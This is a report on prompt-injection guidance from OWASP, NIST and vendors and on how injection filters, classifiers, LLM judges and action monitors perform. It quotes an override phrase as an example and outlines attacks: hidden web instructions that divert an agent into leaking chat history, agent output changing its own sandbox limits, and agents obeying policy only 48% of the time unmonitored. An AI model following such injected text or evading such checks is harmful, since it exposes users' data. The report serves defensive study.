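OWASP already has places for information that changes quickly, which weakens the argument that it publishes too slowly to name filters. AISVS has a research wiki that covers every requirement and rates the maturity of the available tools. According to the project page, the wiki also contains "tooling recommendations", which the same page disclaims for the standard itself. The neutrality rule therefore applies to the formal text but not to everything OWASP publishes around it.

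The other unstated reason, and probably the most important of all, is a lack of comparable test results. To recommend one filter over another, OWASP would need results for both on the same attacks and the same harmless texts, and its process of voting and sorting incidents doesn't produce them. The six Five Eyes agencies come closest to stating this reason when they complain that methods for evaluating agents only partly capture real use. With good comparative data, a neutral body could publish the results and let readers choose.

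### Vendors' part in the guidance

Security companies help write and fund the guidance, and much of this is public. Wilson, who led the 2026 list with Rock Lambros, is an executive at the security company Exabeam. Constantin recommends reading Wilson's published advice with both roles in mind. In a September 2, 2026 press release, OWASP announced four new sponsors for the project behind the list: F5 and WitnessAI at gold level, and Evoke Security and Mondoo at silver. The release also includes statements from five security companies, including Palo Alto Networks, which describes itself as a contributor to the list. The home page of OWASP's *AI Exchange*, the more detailed guide, offers sponsors a chance to "gain visibility in the AI security community".

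Vendors also contributed to the more technical documents. Staff of Lakera, which sold a prompt-injection filter, contributed to OWASP's *Large Language Model Security Verification Standard* (2024), an early attempt at a list of testable requirements. According to Forkast, the company Zenity developed the Agent Control Standard, a specification for controlling agents while they run, and it later passed to OWASP. BriefGlance's *Agent Control Standard Unveils Open Framework for AI Agent Governance* lists Lambros, the co-leader of the Top 10, as one of the standard's coordinators and gives his affiliation as Zenity. Ariel Fogel (2026), a Pillar Security researcher who also contributes to OWASP, wrote when the standard appeared that Pillar was one of its founding contributors.

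Involving these companies makes sense because they see attacks that outsiders don't. No public evidence shows that a vendor changed a ranking or a recommendation. If sellers of filters had controlled the list, they would presumably have promoted filters, but the 2026 edition tells designers to assume that the model will be fooled.

But other companies sell what the new edition recommends. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells identity software, told ReversingLabs that containment is fundamentally a question of identity and authorisation. He would spend less of a budget on hardening the model's inputs and more on limiting what the model can reach. Mend.io, another security vendor, argues in its commentary on the list that neither the model nor its maker should build the system that contains the model. The commentary ends by naming Mend.io products for the job.

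The advice may still be right. David C, who works for a government agency and has no product to sell, argued for limiting privileges eight months before the new edition appeared. His support is better evidence for the advice than a sponsor's endorsement.

OWASP's ties to vendors could also make its documents less specific. Competing companies that write a document together are unlikely to name one company's filter as the best, even if the evidence supports it. OWASP does publish an AI Security Solutions Directory, which it describes in its press release as a way to understand the market. A directory helps buyers find vendors, but without common test results it doesn't help them choose one.

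### Documents that go further

OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* is for developers and begins with how a typical vulnerable application joins its instructions to outside text. It lists bypassing content filters among the main effects of prompt injection, so developers should not expect a filter to be the last line of defence. The cheat sheet is only advice, and a buyer who wants to hold a supplier to requirements needs a standard.

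AISVS 1.0 is such a standard. It contains 191 requirements in twelve chapters, each at one of three levels of assurance. Level 2 covers customer-facing systems and those that process personal data, so it would apply to the email assistant. OWASP suggests that buyers cite individual requirements when they evaluate vendors. Each requirement begins with "Verify that" because it is meant to be something an auditor can confirm by testing or inspection.

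The standard also helps operators decide what to check. LRQA, a company that sells assurance services, reports that AISVS calls for screening tool responses for indirect injections when the tools are connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of linking models to outside software. In the email example, if the assistant fetched the order records through MCP, the operator would have to screen them as well as the incoming mail.

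A testable requirement can still leave the important value unspecified. OWASP's example requirement reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An auditor can check whether a schedule exists, but a company that replaced its credentials every ten years would pass. The screening requirement may have the same weakness. If it requires no more than LRQA's summary suggests, a company could satisfy it with a filter that misses most attacks.

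The Agent Control Standard covers how to connect a filter to an agent. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes it as defining how agent platforms provide "middleware hooks" and how safety policies work through them. A hook is a point at which the platform interrupts the agent and lets other software inspect the next step. For example, before the email assistant sent a reply, a hook could pass the recipient's address to the code that checks it. In their launch release on Business Wire, the standard's backers promoted it on the grounds that none of the existing frameworks specifies the implementation.

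A hook ensures that a check runs, but it doesn't ensure that the check works well. A filter that caught 7% of attacks could fit the standard as well as one that caught 90%. The standard is also new, with its first public version, 0.1.0, dating from May 27, 2026. Microsoft has published a rival, the Agent Control Specification, which is also called ACS. It does a similar job, using a portable file that sets out when and how to apply each policy. A buyer whose supplier promises "ACS support" should ask which of the two it means.

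NIST's overlays could in principle be the most specific of all. Many controls in its general catalogue have blanks for values such as a time limit or frequency, which an overlay can fill in. The overlay for LLM assistants could therefore state how often to retest a filter. Abaya, writing for the consultancy Pellera, reports that this overlay is meant to address prompt injection.

NIST planned five overlays and hoped to publish the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, but the draft has yet to appear. As of October 20, 2026, the only overlay text on the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was an annotated outline from January. The outline covers predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies, but not assistants or agents. The page's title follows a September 2026 executive order that told agencies to write "super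 intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

### Whether guidance should be more prescriptive

Organisations have asked for more detail. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, the announcement that started the project, attributes the plan for "implementation-focused guidelines" to feedback from workshop participants. A company without AI specialists can't easily tell what to buy from the phrase "integrate prompt injection filters", and it may buy whatever its current supplier offers. A definite minimum requirement would protect it from the worst products and give it something to write into a contract.

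Some parts of a system also look settled enough to prescribe. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that the makers of Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and other coding agents adopted hooks independently. It cites research in which agents complied with policy 48% of the time on their own and 93% of the time with an outside monitor checking their actions. These figures measure compliance with policy, not resistance to an attacker, so they support requiring outside enforcement more than requiring any injection filter.

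However, a prescription can be wrong, and people will follow it anyway. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports examples that Fogel gave at a conference in June 2026. In some attacks, a list of permitted commands made the attacker's work easier, because the commands the agent needed were already approved. In others, the agent's output changed the limits of the sandbox that was supposed to contain it. Fogel also discussed Meta's "rule of two", under which an agent working without human approval may have at most two of the three properties in Willison's lethal trifecta. The rule is specific and easy to audit. Fogel called it a helpful heuristic but warned that researchers had already shown attacks that work with only two of the properties present.

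Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, has a broader objection. He told ReversingLabs that reviewers can inspect and approve ordinary software because it stays the same, whereas an agent generates new behaviour each time it runs. He expects companies that hear "contain the damage" to add more approval steps, and thinks they should instead detect failures quickly and correct the cause. This is a fair warning about a checklist that an operator completes once, but it is less persuasive against fixed limits on particular actions, because a rule that the assistant may reply only to the original sender works however unpredictable the assistant is.

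Prescribing defences also carries a risk specific to filters. If a standard named a product or set a minimum score on a published set of attacks, vendors would tune their products to that set and attackers would know what they had to beat. Companies might then give an assistant more power because its filter had passed. These are strong objections to an official list of approved filters, but much weaker objections to requiring vendors to disclose how they tested a filter, what it missed and how many harmless texts it flagged. Buyers can use that information without anyone declaring the product safe.

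## How each kind of filter works

A buyer can learn little from a vendor's test results without knowing what the filter computes. A filter's input, which may be a single email or the full record of an agent's actions, explains many of its mistakes.

One email can illustrate several of them. Suppose the company with the email assistant sells furniture, and a customer who has bought a bookcase writes, "The slip in the box says 'Disregard the earlier instructions and follow this sheet instead.' Which sheet do you mean?" The question is harmless, and the company wrote the quoted sentence, but that sentence resembles the wording of many injections.

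### Pattern lists and stored examples

The simplest filter checks text against a list of hand-written regular expressions, which are search patterns that allow for some variation. One pattern might match "disregard" or "ignore" followed within a few words by "instructions". The filter reports which patterns match, and some tools give each pattern a severity and combine the results. The check takes well under a millisecond on an ordinary computer, so most of the work is maintaining the list.

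The bookcase email matches the example pattern, so the filter flags it. The quotation marks and the question that follows make no difference, because the pattern doesn't cover them. But the operator can see at once why the filter flagged the email and can narrow the pattern. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) counts this transparency as an advantage of rules over classifiers whose decisions are hard to trace.

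Patterns also miss attacks that use paraphrases or languages other than English, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026). David C's objection to deny-lists is similar. Munirathinam, who develops the open-source filter prompt-shield, loosened its matching by adapting a technique biologists use to compare genetic sequences, so that a synonym counts as a partial match. The filter then caught more attacks in one public collection, but its false alarms rose from 3 to 13 on 339 harmless texts containing words typical of attacks.

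A related filter stores past attacks as vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and flags new text whose vector is close to a stored one. This works better on reworded attacks, but as Munirathinam notes, it can't catch an attack whose meaning is unlike anything in the store.

### Small trained classifiers

A classifier learns patterns from labelled examples, so nobody has to write them by hand. Meta's free classifier, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, takes a text of up to 512 tokens, or roughly 380 English words, and labels it "benign" or "malicious". Meta trained it on ordinary web text, user prompts, instructions for LLMs, known attacks, injections Meta created itself, and material from people who had attacked the previous version.

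The "86M" stands for 86 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Their count is the usual measure of a model's size. The 86 million covers only part of this model, and the full download has about 300 million. That is still tiny compared with the models it protects, and it is cheap to run. Groq, a company that runs models for a fee, lists a price of $0.04 per million tokens on its page *Prompt Guard 2 86M*. At that price, filtering a mailbox that receives 2,000 emails a day of 500 tokens each costs four cents a day.

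Systems that use the same classifier can score text in opposite directions. Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall*, the guide to a toolkit that includes Prompt Guard 2, shows a scan that returns a decision, a reason and a score. A malicious example gets "block" with a score of 0.95, and a harmless one gets "allow" with 0.0. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on making agents more robust to injection, also uses Prompt Guard 2, but with a *safety* score, and treats a text as an injection when the score is below 0.5. An operator who copies a threshold from another system should first check whether a high score means danger or safety.

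Prompt Guard 2 also defines an attack narrowly. It is meant to label a text malicious only if the text contains an explicit attempt to override the model's existing instructions. An email that politely asks the assistant for another customer's order details contains no such attempt, so it falls outside the definition. The first version had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it as "too broad to be useful". Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components*, which lists the check for each kind of risk, accordingly assigns attacks that redirect an agent's goal to a different tool.

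The classifier in *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) receives more text, namely the whole request, with the developer's prompt joined to the outside data. The researchers trained it on 20,000 English examples, about half of them injections. The harmless half includes ordinary chatbot requests because these are also instructions, but from a person entitled to give them. A version trained without such requests raised more false alarms on them. The researchers left out multi-turn conversations and tool calls, so the published classifier has had no training on much of what an email agent does.

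PromptShield also turns scores into verdicts differently. A classifier normally picks the more probable label, which treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. Jacob and colleagues instead set the threshold by the rate of false alarms they can accept, as the mailbox's operator could.

False alarms often come from particular words. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, gave a classifier from the company Protect AI the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" The classifier labelled it an injection, and its internal weights were concentrated on "ignore". That word is much more common in collections of attacks than in ordinary text, so a classifier can do well in training by relying on it.

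Li and Liu built their own classifier, since renamed PIGuard, to try to remove this shortcut. They first trained it on about 77,000 texts, a fifth of them injections, and then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so each one the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens, and retrained the classifier from scratch with those sentences added to the training data.

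A small classifier might or might not flag the bookcase email. Meta says Prompt Guard 2 reliably gives its highest scores to text that resembles known injections. This is usually desirable, but it could cause a customer's email to be flagged for quoting such text. PIGuard should be less likely to flag the email, because its training included harmless uses of suspicious words. But neither classifier has any information about the assistant's task if it receives only the email.

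Classifiers can also miss injected instructions in long texts. Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard both have a limit of 512 tokens, and Meta advises operators to split longer texts and scan the parts in parallel. Some classifiers cut off the excess instead. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) describes one that cuts off text after 1,000 characters, so if an operator sends it a long email without splitting it, an instruction near the end reaches the assistant unchecked.

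Splitting avoids this, but each part adds another chance of a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless parts, a harmless attachment with 20 parts has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of raising at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. The classifier also judges each part separately, whereas the main model reads them all together. *GuardNet* (2026) reports research that traced a complete failure of Prompt Guard 2 in one test to this mismatch.

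### Checking a text against the task

A filter can't tell a quoted instruction from an attack without considering the assistant's task. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a writing assistant that calls a grammar checker. The checker returns advice such as "use active voice for clarity", which is an instruction but serves the user's purpose. Many detectors could flag this advice because they treat any instruction in outside material as an attack.

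*AlignSentinel* instead sorts texts into those whose instructions conflict with the task, those whose instructions support it, and those without relevant instructions. It uses a language model's attention weights, which set how much each token influences the processing of another. For an indirect injection, it uses the weights between each token of the outside text and each token of the user's request. Each attention head in each layer computes its own weight, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 weights for each pair of tokens. The simpler version of *AlignSentinel* averages each weight over all the pairs and passes the results to a classifier. A more accurate version processes each pair before averaging, which preserves more detail.

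Jia and colleagues found that texts with conflicting instructions have weaker links to the user's request. Their method requires access to a model's internal calculations, so an operator can't apply it to a model rented through an interface that returns only text.

Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, avoids this requirement by training a separate language model of about 500 million parameters. It receives the user's request along with the retrieved text, writes a short explanation, and then labels the text safe, suspicious or malicious. For training, a larger model wrote and labelled 5,233 synthetic examples, and a still larger one from another family labelled them again without seeing the first labels. Rai trained only on the examples where the two agreed.

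Rai gives the example of "Delete all previous output", which is normal in the manual for a disk utility but suspicious in a news article. Rai tested this with pairs that put the same sentence in a harmless context and a malicious one. The trained model classified both correctly in 75% of pairs, against 17.5% for a pattern filter. The pattern list stops the customer's bookcase email and Prompt Guard 2 may stop it, but Rai's model would probably let it through, since a furniture company's assistant is there to answer questions about assembly sheets.

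Context matters less for most other texts. When Rai hid the user's request, the model's catch rate hardly changed, because most of the attacks were recognisable from the retrieved text alone. Giving the model a wrong request did more harm, raising the false-positive rate from 2.6% to 8.5%. Operators of such a filter therefore have to describe the task to it accurately, which is harder for an assistant with many duties than for one that only summarises.

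The model also fails to flag false information that contains no instruction. Rai gave it 300 passages that another research team had written to make a system answer questions wrongly, and it rated 298 of them safe. Such passages aren't prompt injection in the strict sense, and Rai recommends checking their facts separately.

### Language models as judges

A large general-purpose model needs no special training to compare a text with a task. The operator prompts it with the policy, the assistant's goal and the text to check, and asks for a verdict. A judge is therefore quick to build and change. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) says that anyone who can write a regular expression or an LLM prompt can add a check to its toolkit.

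The choice of model and the wording of the question both matter. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) asked Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, only whether a text contained injected instructions. The model wrongly flagged at least 89% of the clean texts in each of seven tasks. *Send a SCOUT First* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o as a judge and gave it the policy and goal, and it passed 98% of harmless texts. The experiments used different texts, so they don't show how much of the difference came from the stronger model and how much from the fuller question.

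A judge can explain its verdict, but the explanation may not be the actual basis of the verdict, so a reviewer who finds it convincing could be wrong to rely on it. *CourtGuard* (2025) tested a single language model as a detector and found that it often seemed to assume a verdict before giving any reasons. One answer opened by saying that a text looked innocent "at first glance", which already implies that it isn't. The paper suggests that this habit might even help detection, if the model recognises attacks in ways it doesn't put into words.

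HackerDNA objects that an attacker can manipulate a second model too. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) raises the same objection, which applies to any judge. Asking for a one-word verdict limits what a tricked judge can do, but a wrong verdict can still let the attack through.

### Planting a signal and checking whether it survives

Known-answer detection uses a model's susceptibility to injection as the test. The filter gives a separate model an instruction to repeat a secret key, a random string of characters, and to ignore the text that follows. The suspicious text comes next. If the model repeats the key, the filter treats the text as clean. If the key is missing, something in the text has presumably diverted the model. In symbols, where *g* is the detection model, *s* is the instruction containing the key *k*, *x* is the text, and ‖ joins two texts:

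flag *x* if *k* does not appear in *g*(*s* ‖ *x*)

A detection model that resists injections well will repeat the key even when the text contains an injection, so the filter will miss the attack. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the detection model in *DataSentinel* to be more vulnerable than usual. The training alternates between producing injections that would work on the main model but still let the detection model repeat the key, and adjusting the detection model so that it fails to repeat the key on those texts but still repeats it on clean ones. This took about three hours on one graphics card, which would cost $0.90 to rent.

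The published rule gives only a yes or no, because the key is either in the output or not. This makes the filter simple to connect, but the operator has no threshold to adjust if there are too many false alarms. The filter might or might not flag the bookcase email, since a quoted instruction could divert a model trained to be easy to divert.

*DataSentinel* is weakest when the attacker wants the main model to do the same kind of task it is already doing but get the wrong result. For example, someone who wants a hostile review rated as friendly may only need to alter the review, without adding an instruction that would compete with the request to repeat the key.

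Attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions are also difficult to detect. *DataSentinel* flagged all of the examples that Liu and colleagues tried, which came from one automated method. But *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) tested it on a different collection, and it flagged only 38.3%. The paper's explanation is that a request to reveal instructions needn't contain any sign of an attempt to take over the model.

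False alarm rates vary just as much. Liu and colleagues reported almost no false alarms on clean texts that were mostly short, including text messages and single sentences. The same detector flagged more than nine thousand clean CVs in the recruitment test described earlier. A model trained to be easily diverted may fail to repeat the key after reading a long document, even without an attack, though neither experiment tested this explanation.

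### Removing a passage instead of blocking the text

After a filter flags an email, the software can still use part of it. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for long texts, tests a procedure in which *DataSentinel* first decides whether a text contains an injection. If DataSentinel detects one, PromptLocate looks for the injected passage. The software deletes that passage and gives the rest to the main model.

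This is useful when most of the text is valuable, as with a long customer complaint that has one suspicious line. But if the detector misses the injection, PromptLocate never runs, and if PromptLocate finds only part of the injection, the rest may still work. A false alarm is also harder to notice than when the filter blocks the whole email. If the software deleted the quotation from the bookcase email, the assistant would see a question about a sheet but not what the slip said. It might confidently answer the wrong question, and nobody would know the filter had altered the email.

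*RAISED* describes a cruder but more visible arrangement. It runs Prompt Guard 2 on every new tool response and replaces a flagged response in full with a notice that a prompt injection was detected, so the agent can report that information is missing. However, one suspicious comment in an order record would cause the filter to remove the whole record, including the delivery date the customer asked about. A tool could avoid this by returning each comment as a separate item, so that the filter removes only the one it flags.

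### Checking outputs and tool calls

A filter on proposed actions receives a structured request, such as a call to send specific text to a specific email address. If the assistant only proposes to reply to the customer after reading the bookcase email, the filter is unlikely to block the reply, whatever the email quoted.

Rules can handle many of these checks. Munirathinam describes AgentSpec, which provides a language for writing limits on an agent's behaviour, and ClawGuard, which blocks calls whose details violate rules the user has confirmed for the session. Checking a recipient against a rule takes almost no computation, but that rule won't stop a reply that goes to the right customer with the wrong bank details.

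A language model can judge an agent's actions where no simple rule covers the danger. Meta's *AlignmentCheck*, another part of LlamaFirewall, gives a language model a few examples of the task and has it compare the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's stated goal. In Meta's example, an agent planning a beach holiday reads a travel site that contains a hidden instruction. Prompt Guard 2 checks the page first and drops it if it detects an attack. If Prompt Guard 2 misses the instruction and the agent starts summarising the user's chat history, AlignmentCheck should detect that this is unrelated to the holiday and stop the agent before it sends anything.

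AlignmentCheck can therefore catch an injection whose text looks innocent, provided the resulting action doesn't fit the agent's goal. In the holiday example, that mismatch is easy to see. It is harder to see when the agent's goal is to answer customers, because the agent could disclose too much in a reply while still appearing to do its job. To catch this, the judge would need information about what each customer may see.

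This kind of judge also processes more text at each step as the agent's work continues. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record and the judge processes the whole record again after each one, then after ten steps it has processed 55,000 tokens, although the record is only 10,000 tokens long. An operator can reduce this total by running the judge only before important actions, such as sending an email, but the judge will then detect a diverted agent later.

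According to Munirathinam, a system called MELON takes a third approach, running the main model twice and comparing the resulting tool calls. It needs no list of suspicious words, but the second run uses much of the compute that the first does.

An ordinary text classifier is less promising here. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, notes that most guardrail models are trained on an agent's inputs and outputs rather than its inner workings. A tool call written as a list of names and values may look nothing like the classifier's training data.

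Output checks can be useful even when there is no attacker. CodeShield, a component of LlamaFirewall, analyses the code that agents write. In Meta's example, an agent copies an insecure database query from a popular web post. Prompt Guard 2 correctly flags nothing, because the post contains no injection. CodeShield rejects the code for its security flaw, and would do the same if an attacker had caused it.

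### Time, money and the size of the filter

Published times per check range from a fraction of a millisecond to several seconds. The table's figures from Zhang, Li and colleagues are averages over 450 texts.

| Filter | Time per check | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | about 0.2 ms | Zhang, Li and colleagues |
| PIGuard | 15 ms | Li and Liu |
| PIGuard | about 450 ms | Zhang, Li and colleagues |
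| Prompt Guard 2, 22M version | 19 ms | Meta |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M version | 92 ms | Meta |
| *AlignSentinel* | about 58 ms | Zhang, Li and colleagues |
| Rai's model | 293–404 ms | Rai |
| *DataSentinel*, 1-billion-parameter version | 0.7 s | Liu and colleagues |
| *DataSentinel*, 7-billion-parameter version | 1.6 s | Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 1.5 s | Zhang, Li and colleagues |
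| GPT-4o as a judge | 7.9 s | Li and Liu |

The times in the table are only a rough guide. PIGuard's differ by a factor of thirty between rows, and GPT-4o's by a factor of five, presumably because hardware, text length and set-up differed. An operator should time a filter on its own system.

Batching also makes a large difference to speed. Rai's model takes about 300 to 400 milliseconds for a single text because it writes its explanation before the label, but only 37 milliseconds per text when it processes 32 at once. A company that sorts its mailbox overnight can use batches, but a live chat filter has to check each message while the customer waits. The delays also add up in an agent. If the larger Prompt Guard 2 checks ten tool responses one after another at 92 milliseconds each, the task takes almost a second longer.

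The faster filters are mostly the smaller ones, and smaller models generally understand less. Red Hat says a guardrail has to be quick, so it uses a less capable model, which can fail to decode an instruction that the main model decodes and follows. The alternative, it says, is a guardrail as capable as the main model, which makes every request take longer and use more tokens.

Language is one example of the first problem. PromptShield's training data is all in English, and Meta reports testing Prompt Guard 2 in eight languages. If a customer writes in Welsh, the main model may be able to interpret the email when the filter can't. An operator could send emails in unsupported languages to a person, but would first have to detect the language.

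Input filters also have a theoretical limit. Zhang, Li and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Ball and colleagues that uses cryptography to establish impossibility results for input filters weaker than the model they protect. Such a proof rules out a guarantee that a small filter will catch everything, but it gives no estimate of how often the filter will fail on a company's actual mail.

Experiments suggest that larger models catch more attacks, but not consistently. Jacob and colleagues trained several models on the same data and compared them at a false-positive rate of 1%. The smallest, with 61 million parameters, caught 8% of attacks, and the largest, with 8 billion, caught 95%. However, a model with 223 million parameters caught more attacks than a model from the same family with 751 million.

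A small filter can detect some kinds of attack better than a much larger one. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that a classifier based on DeBERTa, a family of small models from Microsoft, missed none of the tool-related attacks in their test, while GPT-4o missed about a fifth. But GPT-4o did better overall and raised far fewer false alarms.

The second half of Red Hat's dilemma also needs qualification, because an equally capable filter doesn't necessarily double the waiting time. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the larger version of *DataSentinel* was almost as big as the 8-billion-parameter model it protected, but it added only about 10% to that model's average of 15.3 seconds per task. This is probably because it writes only a short key, while the main model writes a full answer. A judge has the same advantage if it returns one word rather than a long explanation.

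The company still pays for the input the judge reads, however. If the main model reads a 2,000-token email thread and a judge at the same price reads it too, the company pays for 4,000 input tokens, even if the judge answers in a single word. It can reduce the delay by running both models at once and holding back the reply until the judge has finished. This is reasonable for an assistant that only drafts replies, but an agent that can use tools might act before the judge has finished.

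Another way to save money is to use the expensive judge only for doubtful cases. Usually, a cheap filter handles the inputs it can classify with high confidence and passes the rest to the judge. The judge therefore can't correct mistakes the cheap filter makes with high confidence.

SCOUT, the system that Zhang, Li and colleagues propose, tries to reduce such mistakes by choosing which filters to use for each text. It finds the ten most similar texts in a collection of 400 and looks up how each filter performed on them. A 4-billion-parameter model then estimates which filters will be right about the new text. SCOUT takes a vote among the filters the model selects, and consults GPT-4o if they disagree too much and the model predicts that GPT-4o will be correct.

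On the researchers' own test, SCOUT took 40% less time than sending every text to GPT-4o and missed 46% fewer attacks, because it could use small filters where they outperformed GPT-4o. But it let through only 93% of harmless texts, while GPT-4o let through 98%. For the company with 2,000 harmless emails a day, that would mean about 140 false alarms instead of 40. Reviewing the extra 100 emails could easily cost more than the computing time saved.

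## Catch rates, false alarms and the choice of threshold

How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Suppose, using invented figures, that a filter checks 1,000,000 texts, 100 of which are attacks, and that it catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts. It flags 95 attacks and 9,999 harmless texts. Under 1% of its alarms are real, so a reviewer has to open about 106 flagged texts for each attack found. If the filter wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless texts and still catches 95% of attacks, there are about 1,000 false alarms, and almost 9% of alarms are real.

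The furniture company would receive a million emails in about 500 days, so at the 1% setting it would get 20 false alarms a day and a real one roughly every five days. This could be worthwhile if someone only has to glance at each flagged email and a successful attack would leak customers' addresses. But a reviewer who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row may dismiss the real one too. If the filter blocks emails instead of flagging them, 20 customers a day get no answer.

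### Catch rates when false alarms must be rare

The second half of the illustration is optimistic, because a threshold that reduces false alarms also lets more attacks through. Jacob and colleagues measured this trade-off on about 24,000 texts from collections they had not used to train their own filter, PromptShield. They adjusted each filter's threshold to reach four false-positive rates and recorded the share of attacks it still caught:

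| Filter | 1% false positives | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, 8 billion parameters | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptShield, 184 million parameters | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0% |
| PIGuard | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Fmops | 13.0% | 8.4% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 7.1% | 3.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

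Most of the zeros mean that only a threshold that flags nothing met the target. In the illustration, lowering the larger PromptShield's false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would mean 9,000 fewer false alarms but about 30 more missed attacks out of 100.

The usual summary score, AUC (area under the curve), doesn't show how many attacks a filter catches at a particular false-positive rate. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. It averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use. Prompt Guard 1 had a higher AUC than PIGuard, 0.874 to 0.765, but caught fewer attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

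PromptShield had an advantage because its makers designed the test and trained the filter on similar material. They also set the thresholds on the test texts, and later wrote that they should have used separate data. The catch rates therefore assume that an operator guesses the right threshold in advance. At the lowest false-positive rate, that threshold depends on at most a dozen harmless texts.

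### Comparisons of open and commercial filters

Evidence on commercial filters is thinner. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the built-in filters of three large, unnamed cloud platforms. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. The team tested every filter on its strictest setting, using 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks that had worked before, and finished before March 10, 2025.

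The first platform's input filter blocked 0.1% of the harmless prompts and 53% of the jailbreaks. The second blocked 0.6% of the harmless prompts and 91% of the jailbreaks, and the third blocked 13.1% and 92%. The third platform stopped two more jailbreaks than the second but also blocked 125 more harmless prompts. Of the 131 harmless prompts it blocked, 95 were maths questions. All three platforms blocked at least one harmless request to review code. The study helps a company choose a filter for a chatbot, but it did not test instructions hidden in emails or documents.

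Open filters have had more scrutiny. Munirathinam ran the pattern-based prompt-shield on three outside collections totalling more than 8,000 attacks, and found that pattern matching's catch rate levelled off at 35–45% on subtle indirect injections.

The most useful comparison for an agent's operator is *Passing the Test You Trained On* by Liu (2026), who is not the Liu of *DataSentinel*. Liu tested 15 open detectors, and two language models as judges, on what an agent's tools return, using three test sets. Two come from simulated agents. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and messaging, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. The third, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and code with planted instructions.

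Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task, without any attack or language model, to get texts that were certainly harmless. Liu then planted attacks, replayed the same calls and labelled an output as injected if it had changed. The catch rates below come from 432 injected and 585 harmless outputs for AgentDojo, 584 injected and 1,533 harmless outputs for τ-bench, and 2,435 injected and 1,200 harmless texts for BIPIA. The blocked tasks come from a separate run of 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, with each filter at its default threshold. A task counts as blocked if the filter flags any of its outputs.

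| Filter | Harmless AgentDojo tasks blocked | Catch rate at 1% false positives: AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
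| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

A buyer who looked only at BIPIA would choose PIGuard, which would stop more than half of an agent's harmless tasks. In one of these tasks, PIGuard gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a tool's short confirmation that it had updated a password.

False alarms were more predictable than catch rates. Most filters that often flagged harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo also did so in τ-bench. But a filter's false-alarm rate on ordinary prose did not predict its rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails, but 30% of tool outputs in AgentDojo and 67% in τ-bench.

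Horizon-Labs is the best candidate here for the email assistant, though the simulations are tidier than real systems. Liu also chose where to insert the attacks in τ-bench, and the 1% threshold for AgentDojo depends on about six harmless outputs. All the attacks were prewritten, so Liu treats the catch rates as upper bounds.

### Harmless texts that resemble attacks

A filter that raises few false alarms on everyday text can still raise many on text that discusses instructions or security, like the bookcase email. Li and Liu built the NotInject test to measure this. They looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in collections of attacks than in harmless text. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise then removed irrelevant words from the list. GPT-4o-mini used the remaining words to write 339 harmless sentences, 113 each with one, two and three of the words, and the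 researchers checked the sentences by hand.

| Filter | NotInject texts flagged | Other harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 99% | 73% | 97% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43% | 14% | 49% |
| PIGuard | 13% | 14% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 9% | 79% |
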